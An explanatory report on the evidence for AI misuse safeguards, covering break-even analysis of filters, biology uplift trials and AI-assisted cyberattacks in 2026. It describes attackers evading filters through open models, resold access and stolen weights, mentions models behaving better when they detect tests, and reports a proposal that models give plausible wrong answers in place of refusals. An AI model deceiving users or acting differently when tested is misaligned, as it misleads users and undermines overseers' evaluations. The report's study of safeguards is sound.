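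Suppose that 80% of the blocked malicious users find a substitute, so the filter prevents 1.9 attempts. Dividing $50,000 by 1.9 gives a break-even loss of about $26,300 per attempt. The filter is worth having if the average attempt it prevents would have done more expected harm than that.

Suppose that a successful attempt would cause a $10 billion catastrophe. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, its expected harm is $10,000 and the filter fails the test. The filter passes if the chance is one in 100,000, which raises the expected harm to $100,000. The threshold for passing is a chance of about one in 380,000.

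Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters to the break-even loss.

| Change to the example | Attempts truly prevented | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.9 | $26,300 |
| The filter catches every malicious session | 2.0 | $25,000 |
| The filter catches only half of them | 1.0 | $50,000 |
| The filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions | 1.9 | $2,600 |
| Each false positive costs $50 | 1.9 | $263,000 |
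| 98% of blocked malicious users find a substitute | 0.19 | $263,000 |
| Only 1 session in the million is malicious | 0.19 | $263,000 |

The catch rate, which most safety tests measure, matters least here. Raising it from 95% to 100% barely changes the result. The chance of success matters most, because a tenfold change in it turns a failure into a pass, and for a catastrophe nobody knows it to within a factor of ten. Substitution matters second most, since a rise from 80% to 98% removes nine-tenths of the benefit.

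The formula also simplifies in ways that can mislead. It assumes that a blocked person either finds an equally good substitute or has no chance of success. In practice, someone may continue with a library and a lower chance of success, in which case the formula should use the model's uplift. It also leaves out the benefit of delaying an attacker. An average cost of $5 is a poor guide to the loss for a vaccine researcher whose project stops for a week.

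Governments have used break-even analysis for other dangers that are hard to predict. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), a study of restrictions on chemicals that people can turn into bombs, quotes the US budget office's advice to ask how small the unmeasured benefits could be before a rule yields no net gain. *FSMA Intentional Adulteration FRIA*, an impact analysis of a US rule on deliberate contamination of food, found that the rule would break even if it prevented one catastrophic attack, with thousands of deaths, every 270 to 470 years.

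A government can use a figure like that to see how well a rule has to work, but not whether it does. The National Academies similarly note that none of the budget office's methods in itself deals with the link between a rule and its expected benefits. Ziosi and colleagues call cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty. One alternative they describe is to test each option against many plausible futures. In the example, the filter loses a net $31,000 if the chance of success is one in a million, but gains about $1.85 million if it is one in 10,000. A cautious company might keep the filter even if it thinks the lower chance is more likely. That is sensible up to a point, but with the same reasoning someone could justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster.

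### What each kind of study can show

Researchers have several ways to replace invented inputs with real ones. Each covers only part of the causal chain.

| Study design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Block-rate test: testers send harmful requests and count how many get through | How well the barrier holds against those requests | Whether real attackers would have succeeded, or gone elsewhere |
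| Randomised uplift trial: chance decides which volunteers get the model | Whether the model makes people better at a task | How many people would attempt the task in earnest |
| Before-and-after comparison | Whether harm changed when the safeguard arrived | Whether the safeguard caused the change |
| Staggered rollout: places get the safeguard at different times | Its effect, if all the places would otherwise have followed the same trend | Effects that spill over into the comparison places |
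| Synthetic control: a weighted mix of unaffected places stands in for the affected one | Its effect on a single place or service | Anything reliable, if no mix matched the place beforehand |
| Random holdout: the company leaves the safeguard off for a few users chosen by chance | Its effect on what people do on that service | What they do on other services |
| Incident count | That a kind of harm occurs, and how | How common it is |

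Block-rate tests are easy enough to run before every launch, but the score depends on who is attacking and how long they keep trying. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over.

An uplift trial comes closer to real harm because it measures whether people complete a task. Most of these trials compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet, so they test the model rather than its safeguards. Testing the safeguards requires a third group that uses the model with its filters on. The difference in results between the two groups with a model is the safeguards' effect on that task.

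These trials face some problems specific to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people in the comparison group may secretly use a chatbot, which makes the model look less useful than it is, and that the company may update the model during the trial. It recommends keeping the same model version throughout and monitoring what participants use. Small samples are another problem. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists two laboratory studies with eight and ten participants. Studies that small would miss all but very large effects.

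Larger trials are slow. One with 153 novices in a biology laboratory cost $1.9 million and took the full attention of four people for more than a year, according to a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four new frontier models came out while it ran. It covered only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work, and a comparable study of expert teams would be much harder to set up. Trials may also understate how much a model can help a practised user. In this one, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped them find out what went wrong in an experiment.

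Before-and-after comparisons use real behaviour, but other things change at the same time. If reported fraud falls in the month after a company tightens its filter, the reason may be that police arrested a gang. A comparison group helps with this. If fraud falls from 100 cases to 70 where the safeguard applies, and from 100 to 90 where it doesn't, the safeguard's estimated effect is a fall of 20 cases, because fraud would have fallen by 10 anyway.

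US age-verification laws for pornography sites, though unrelated to AI, show how much a staggered rollout can reveal. Twenty-five states have introduced these laws on different dates since 2023. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking everyone in most of those states, while some of its rivals ignored the laws. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) tracked the browsing of a panel of about 550,000 Americans. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Another 30 continued through VPNs, which hide a user's location, 10 moved to sites that ignored the law, and only 10 stopped.

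So of the 50 hours that the restrictions affected, 40 continued through other routes, which happens to match the 80% in the worked example. Applying that figure to cybercrime or biology would be a mistake, because the panel included only adults, missed private browsing, and tracked people looking for something legal that many other sites offer for free. Someone planning an attack may be more determined, or may need something much harder to replace.

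In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) studied the same laws with synthetic controls and Google search data. Three months after a law passed, searches for Pornhub, the main site that complied, were down 51%, searches for a large site that did not comply were up 48.1%, and searches for VPNs were up 23.6%. These figures can't show how many people switched sites, because the percentages start from different totals. Google also places a VPN user wherever the VPN server is, so some people who still visited Pornhub would have dropped out of their state's figures. In both studies, people adapted, but only Brown and colleagues could measure how, because they knew where their panellists lived. They found that VPNs preserved three times as many hours as rival sites gained.

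AI companies could create similar evidence by introducing a filter in some countries a month before others. If the filter reaches everyone on the same day, researchers can't compare countries with and without it.

A random holdout would separate cause from coincidence even better, because chance alone decides who gets the safeguard. It suits reversible, low-stakes measures, such as a reminder to take a break, or a choice between two filters that both seem safe enough. Switching off a bioweapons filter for randomly chosen users would be indefensible. It would also teach the company little, because if 10 sessions in a million were malicious, a 1% holdout of that million would contain only 0.1 malicious sessions on average.

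Incident counts are the weakest evidence of a safeguard's effect, though they are useful for learning how harm happens. Hoffmann cautions that the AI Incident Database, which had more than 1,200 entries by October 2025, depends on journalism and so over-represents incidents that attract attention. Outsiders usually cannot tell which model was involved, so they cannot judge a particular company's filter. Counts may also rise just because more people use AI, even if the risk to each user has fallen.

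### When the harm is too rare to count

Counting outcomes hardly works for the worst harms. Suppose a safeguard halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is about 90% without the safeguard and 95% with it, so such a decade is almost no evidence either way. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the models, safeguards and attackers would all change many times in that period.

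A lack of recorded catastrophes can still show that an estimate of harm is too high. In the version of the worked example where the filter passed, 10 sessions per million were malicious, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of success. At those rates, a service with a billion sessions a month would face 10,000 attempts a month, and even with the filter it would contribute to about one $10 billion catastrophe a year. People would notice that, so for harm on that scale, malicious sessions must be rarer than in the example or success less likely. Either would make the filter harder to justify.

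Researchers therefore need measures of what happens before harm occurs. They can record how long it takes to get past a safeguard, how well people do on harmless tasks that need the same skills as harmful ones, how quickly a company detects misuse, and how many banned users return. They can also track the black-market price of a working jailbreak, which should rise if jailbreaks become harder to find.

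*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn such measures into an estimate of risk. Testers try to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how many succeed over time. A ban counts as extra time, because a real attacker would have to open a new account. The developer separately estimates how a novice's chance of causing harm grows with the time spent trying, and how much time such people are willing to spend. Together, the test results and these estimates give the expected harm without the model, with an unguarded model, and with a guarded one. Subtracting the guarded figure from the unguarded one gives the benefit of the safeguards, and subtracting the no-model figure from the guarded one gives the risk that remains from releasing the model.

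This measure is much more useful than a block rate because it accounts for safeguards that work by making misuse too slow to be worth the trouble. It still relies partly on guesswork, since the estimates of what attackers would do come partly from surveys of experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tries to limit the guesswork by first estimating each step of a scenario in which attackers don't use language models, largely from historical frequencies and past cases. That works better for fraud and hacking, which have long records, than for engineered epidemics. The usefulness of all such measures also depends on how closely they track the final harm. If a filter doubles the time a jailbreak takes but attackers switch to an open-weight model, the measure improves even though the harm stays the same.

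### What only the companies know

Bengio and colleagues name "limited evidence on how effective safeguards are" across real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers. They also find that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring, and that commercial incentives encourage them to withhold important information. Ziosi and colleagues similarly call the evidence that controls work for the most advanced AI "severely limited". They contrast AI with older industries, where engineers know the limits of their safety measures from long experience.

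This lack of evidence is a problem for all three camps. Defenders of safeguards cannot point to a measured fall in catastrophic risk, and critics cannot show that safeguards have failed to reduce it. People who would put protection outside the model also lack strong evidence, since Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most measures to make society more resilient work against AI-related harm.

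Only the company has much of the missing information, including how many sessions it handled, how many it flagged, how often a reviewer agreed with the flag, and which banned users came back. An outsider who hears that a filter affects 5% of sessions cannot tell how many people that is, or whether they are curious students or persistent criminals. Publishing everything would help attackers and expose private conversations, but a company could let independent researchers examine the records in confidence, or publish totals that identify nobody.

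Even full access to one company's records would not show substitution, because the company can't see what people do after they leave. Brown and colleagues could measure it only because their panel recorded visits to more than 200,000 adult sites. A panel of volunteers could measure substitution among ordinary chatbot users, but criminals are unlikely to volunteer. To track criminals, companies would have to share information about banned accounts, or researchers would have to study the forums where attackers trade tools.

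### Six questions to ask of any safeguard

1. Who is protected? It may be strangers, the user or the company's reputation. The answer determines which harm to measure, and whether the user's consent matters.
2. Does it lower successful harm? Completed frauds or injuries are the best evidence, and for rare disasters the next best is the added time, cost or failure that the safeguard imposes on attackers.
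3. Does the activity move elsewhere? If it moves to a service that nobody monitors, the safeguard may even make the harm harder to detect.
4. Who bears the errors? The 10,000 false positives in the worked example cost $5 each if they fall on 10,000 people. If they all fall on the same 100 researchers, each of them loses $500, and perhaps a project.
5. Would a narrower version do as well? If the filter in the example caught only 80% of malicious sessions but wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless ones, it would prevent 1.6 attempts instead of 1.9, at a tenth of the cost. The break-even loss would fall from $26,300 to about $3,100.
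6. Does anyone revise it when the evidence changes? Anthropic did so with Fable 5's biology filter. It is better still if a company says in advance which results would make it tighten or relax a rule, because outsiders can then check whether it does.

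## Biology: how much danger current models add

The case for strict filters is strongest in biology. Very few people try to start an epidemic, but one who succeeded could kill an enormous number of people, because an infection keeps spreading after the attacker stops. A filter can therefore pass the break-even test even if it blocks many harmless requests, but attacks are too rare to measure its benefit by counting deaths.

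Researchers mostly measure uplift instead, since it limits how much harm a filter could prevent.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest trial of this kind is the $1.9 million study whose cost and length the METR researcher described. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran it between June and August 2025, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the results. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

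The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help without that filtering. Participants had a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

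The five tasks modelled parts of viral reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Three of them formed the core of the process: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. For safety, the tasks used an adeno-associated virus, which can't replicate by itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

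| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The last row shows the main outcome, which Active Site chose before the trial began. Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, having no effect, or raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without it.

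The range is so wide because only nine people finished. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 and AI would have appeared to help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% needs roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had.

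In cell culture, one of the five tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the four tasks after the warm-up, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it's probably the best single estimate from the trial. It suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for novices using models from mid-2025.

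The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and the virus was easier to make than influenza. But the participants had only 156 hours and could not ask anyone for advice, even on an internet forum. An attacker could spend much longer and ask for help.

### Why better answers did not produce more finished work

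The result surprised many people because models were already beating experts on written tests. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026).

Novices can benefit from this knowledge when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, or about three and a half times as high. That is still a much larger effect than Active Site found in the laboratory.

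On three of the four tests that had expert scores, novices with AI beat experts without it. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't mean the novices had become as capable as the experts. On several tests, the models scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices sometimes made the answers worse.

The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing or watching. It is easier to tell a novice in writing to keep cells free of contamination than to describe what healthy cells look like. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI group lost some confidence in AI, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

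Tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends heavily on it. The AI group did worst, relative to the others, at assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Its members asked for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed participants' conversations and also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. They report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, which makes the Active Site result a weaker guide to the present. A novice with a newer model might still fail to finish the work, because following correct instructions takes manual skill that a novice may lack.

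AI may also add less when people have time to find good information themselves. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, every participant received the scientific paper that described the relevant method. The advantage of AI disappeared in that test, where people with AI scored 0.53 and people without it scored 0.58. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper meant participants didn't need to search, which is where AI would have helped. Eight weeks with a search engine might have had a similar effect in the laboratory.

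Automation could help people carry out laboratory work that they understand but lack the skill to do. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which an OpenAI model from 2025 wrote and ran a protocol that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA. This is a single step, and an attacker would need access to such a robot, but it would otherwise require some manual skill. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the current evidence on laboratory work mixed and concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis.

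### Experts may gain more than novices

Some critics think the trial should have studied experts rather than novices. An expert can recognise a wrong answer, ask a better question and carry out the advice, so a model should become dangerous first when experts use it. If companies wait until novices succeed, they will notice the danger late. Some past attackers were not novices. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

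The main objection to the argument for studying experts is that novices far outnumber them. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a massive scale if they could. A country of 300 million people with 200,000 biology PhDs would then contain 300 such people, but on average only 0.2 of them would have a PhD in biology. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely as a novice to succeed for the two groups to pose equal risk. If a novice's chance is close to zero, an expert's could easily be thousands of times higher. The argument for studying experts is therefore strong, although it does not make novices irrelevant.

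Experts are harder to study because there are fewer of them and their skills vary more. Anthropic has run several small paper-based trials. In one, reported with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail.

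The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview users' protocols were also significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and even the best one contained two critical failures. If the scores are taken literally, every plan would have failed, so a better score did not mean a better chance of success. A better score might still matter to a skilled team, which could find and fix two mistakes more easily than six. The trial is also too small to support fine comparisons. People using Opus 4.5, the oldest of the three models, averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those using Opus 4.6, although they had four days for the task, while the others had three.

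Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate Mythos Preview on a scale from 0 to 4. The median score was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. Several thought it helped most in areas the user knew little about. One warned that this might be an illusion, because people struggle to spot errors outside their own field.

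### What Anthropic reports about its newer models

Anthropic's claims became stronger with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The company uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model passes the first if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use *known* weapons of catastrophic potential. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5 passes, but treats it as if it does. A model passes the second if it could replace the rare experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop a *novel* weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of this threshold, but called the judgement "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. It thinks the model can probably speed up expert teams working on such weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

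Part of the evidence is the virus-shell test, in which Mythos 5 had the best results of any model. But every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 beat the specialised protein software, including the Opus model that answered when Fable 5's filter blocked a question. Mythos 5 stood out mainly because it stayed accurate when the researchers supplied potentially misleading training data, which made the older models worse. Mythos 5 therefore showed better scientific judgement, but the Opus model already had most of the basic skill.

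Anthropic's strongest evidence came from an exercise with a harmless purpose. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist outperformed all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

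This is impressive, but every team had the model, so the exercise did not directly measure what they could have done without it. The result was also fragile, because with only five or six teams, one unusually good biologist could change the order. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September, the specialist teams came out slightly ahead, although the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. Both results suggest that AI narrows specialists' advantage in planning, but neither shows by how much.

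The model's weaknesses were similar in both releases. It rarely produced new ideas, made its plans too complicated and stated guesses too confidently. Users who knew enough to challenge its recommendations caught more of the errors, while other users left them in their work. In an earlier trial with Mythos 5, five teams tried to plan a biological catastrophe, and scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every plan.

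In August, Anthropic said publicly that Fable 5 could provide "significant uplift" to a malicious actor. The published trials support a narrower claim, that the model saves experts time and improves their written plans. Anthropic acknowledged in June that it could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

Other trials of models from 2026 appear to have the same limitation. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with either an early version of the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans. The trial also had no group using only the internet, so even a perfect tie would show that Beam helped the novices no more than Kimi K3 did, but not how much either model helped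 beyond what the internet already offers. Reflection says that laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

The Active Site result can't show that filters on today's models are unnecessary, because the models in that trial are more than a year old, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer ones give better advice on the work the novices failed at. But the trial does give a reason to doubt any estimate of danger based only on written tests, including Anthropic's.

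### From uplift to the risk of an outbreak

Even a precise measurement of uplift would not show how many epidemics a model might cause. Parry, Williams and colleagues tried to link the two in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, before and after the Active Site results were known.

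Most respondents had expected AI to help much more. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the furthest off, forecasting 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the closest, forecasting 8% and 16%.

Respondents also estimated how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before they saw the trial results and 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The results made them somewhat less worried, but most of their concern had never depended on novices using chatbots. For example, their definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents.

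Parry and colleagues then asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. Given that fivefold uplift, the median estimate of outbreak risk roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. It makes sense that the risk would grow less than the uplift, since an attacker must also obtain materials and spread the disease, and some outbreaks would have nothing to do with AI.

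For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, a rise of 0.4 percentage points in annual risk amounts to 400 expected deaths a year. If filters prevented a tenth of those deaths, they would save 40 lives a year on average, which would justify a good deal of inconvenience. But these numbers can't settle the matter. Before the trial, the middle half of the respondents gave outbreak risks ranging from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Respondents were also judging how worrying a trial result would be as a sign of the general state of AI, not estimating how many deaths a filter on one company's model would prevent.

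The respondents also did not expect a fivefold uplift soon. After seeing the results, they gave a median forecast of 7% for the AI group's success rate in a repeat trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They had overestimated AI in the first trial, so they may have corrected too far, and only another laboratory trial can show whether they did.

### Whether a filter would stop an attack

Anthropic ran most of its weapons trials on versions of its models without the usual safeguards. That is the right way to find out how dangerous a model could be, but these trials did not test whether the filter on the public version would stop an attacker.

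Zhang and colleagues say that 89.6% of the participants who used AI in their study had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly reduce misuse. But the figure counts participants whose written responses gave no indication of difficulty, which is weaker evidence than participants saying it was easy. The participants were also answering test questions, not planning attacks. They used 2025 models released before Fable 5's much broader biology filter, so the result is a fair warning about the older safeguards but poor evidence about the current ones.

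Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter people better than refusals, because a determined user who is refused will know to look elsewhere. This would be dangerous when a legitimate user is flagged by mistake. A vaccine researcher who is refused can ask someone else, but might act on a convincing wrong answer.

The kind of attacker also matters. Anthropic's best evidence of danger concerns skilled and well-resourced teams, and it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Yet Anthropic admits that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model, though it does not believe such states are making this a priority. A filter is likely to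 do less against them than against a small group with some scientific training and no intelligence service. The case for a filter is fairly good for that middle group, whose members know enough to use the advice but may lack the means to steal a model, although no published laboratory trial has tested people like them.

METR argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial proves the need, because both trials and good filters take many months. This is sensible for a model that stays on the company's own servers, since the company can tighten or loosen the filter as evidence arrives. But someone has to keep gathering that evidence. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the novel-weapons threshold, and biology experts who had tried both models rated it no higher than Mythos 5. Anthropic still kept its strict limits on research biology for Mythos 5.1 as a precaution.

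A laboratory trial would test the filters themselves if it added a group using a model with the filters on. METR says that another model is straightforward to add once the participants are there, because most of the costs are fixed. The trial would still need far more people than Active Site had, and some of them would have to try hard to get past the filters, as a real attacker would.

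## Cyberattacks: whether blocked attackers go elsewhere

Cybercrime is a better test than biological attacks of the claim that safeguards achieve little because wrongdoers can switch to another model. Hardly anyone tries to start an epidemic, but criminals break into computer networks every day, and in the autumn of 2026 a growing number of them used AI to do it.

### What the substitution argument claims

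The argument is that a filter on one model prevents an attack only if the attacker has no comparable tool. A tool is comparable if it is good enough for the job, at a price and level of difficulty the attacker will accept, even if it doesn't match the filtered model at everything.

How many break-ins a filter prevents depends on the target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang has a 40% chance of breaking into a neglected network with a leading model and a 38% chance with a free one. A perfect filter on the leading model would leave the gang with the free one and prevent two break-ins per 100 attempts. Against a well-maintained network, the chances might be 10% and 2%, and the same filter would prevent eight.

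Some security experts think the free tools are already good enough for a lot of crime. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls guardrails on hosted models "modestly effective" but argues that sophisticated users can turn to open models. He would focus on limiting the damage from misuse. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, worries more about unskilled people. He points out that doctors know how to poison someone but rarely do it, because the long training that gives them the skill also gives them an ethical code. AI offers the ability without the training, and he doesn't expect companies' guardrails to prevent this in the long term.

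An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, cites an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Kimi was competitive with leading models on structured security tasks but not as good at discovering and exploiting flaws. If that pattern is general, a filter on a leading model would do less to prevent routine attacks, for which blocked attackers could switch to an open-weight model, than attacks that depend on a previously unknown flaw.

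### How attackers worked in the autumn of 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), attackers take software that security professionals wrote for testing networks and run it with cheap open models or with companies' hosted models, using access that illegal resellers sell without permission. The software then scans everything the victim has connected to the internet for weaknesses and tries to exploit them in quick succession.

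According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses were new, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. They changed the speed, cost and persistence of attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency also found the attacks noisy and easy to detect, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. So these were mostly attacks on neglected networks, where a free model does almost as well as a leading one.

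They did not require much skill either. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without saying where to look, and the model found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Some months earlier, a beginner would have had trouble replacing Fable with a small model and a clever harness, but by the autumn other people had built the harness and beginners could download it.

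The US government saw the same trend. In a public warning on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the FBI said AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure, governments and law enforcement had been under way since "at least October". ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) Skinner (2026) adds in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Neither agency gave a count.

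Other sources give rough numbers. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 security companies, which reported that breaches had risen by 30% to 100% and blamed AI, though not every company agreed. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, but probably only some of those breaches involved AI.

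This is good evidence that AI-assisted attacks rose, but weaker evidence that total attacks rose by as much, since some criminals will have replaced older tools with AI. Martin (2026) wrote on 3 November, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that the number of newly discovered flaws was surging but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Investigators may also be getting better at recognising AI-assisted attacks, because some tools leave distinctive traces.

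These figures cannot show whether filters worked. A critic could argue that attackers avoided them by using open models, but a defender could reply that this left attackers with weaker tools, and that the autumn would have been worse if anyone could have used the strongest models without restriction. To decide between these views, investigators would have to record which model each attacker used and whether the attacker had tried another first.

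Attackers may also choose open models because they are cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that one long simulated attack costs about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, which got less far. At those prices, attacking 1,000 networks would cost about $85,000 with an Anthropic model or $1,200 with DeepSeek. Many criminals would pick DeepSeek even if no model had a filter, so Anthropic's filters neither stopped those criminals nor drove them away.

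The trade in resold access suggests that free models aren't good enough for everyone. Some buyers may just want a discount, but others presumably want a hosted model and can't open an account in their own name, or are afraid to. A filter that checks every request still applies to these buyers. A ban works less well, because when the company closes a reseller's account, the attacker can buy access from another reseller.

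There are other signs that restrictions have had some effect. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) lists restricted access among the barriers that had kept criminals from adopting AI, along with high costs and little incentive to change tactics. Researchers told Axios that these barriers were starting to fall. Some attackers also continue to use models that companies monitor. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says Anthropic's records of misuse contain evidence that AI let unsophisticated attackers work at the level of far more capable ones. But those records leave out everyone who went elsewhere, probably including many of the most skilled attackers.

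### How far behind the open models are

A filter on a leading company's newest model can deny attackers only the abilities that open models still lack. Researchers usually measure this gap as the number of months since the best closed model reached the score that the best open model has now.

AISI measured the gap in the summer of 2026 with two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it rests on fewer tests, and the simulated networks had nobody defending them. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025, so it had narrowed.

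In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in an analysis listed on its *Open-weight models* page. The best open model by then was GLM-5.3. The two figures suggest that the gap had not disappeared, but they don't show that it widened again over the summer, because Epoch and AISI use different tests.

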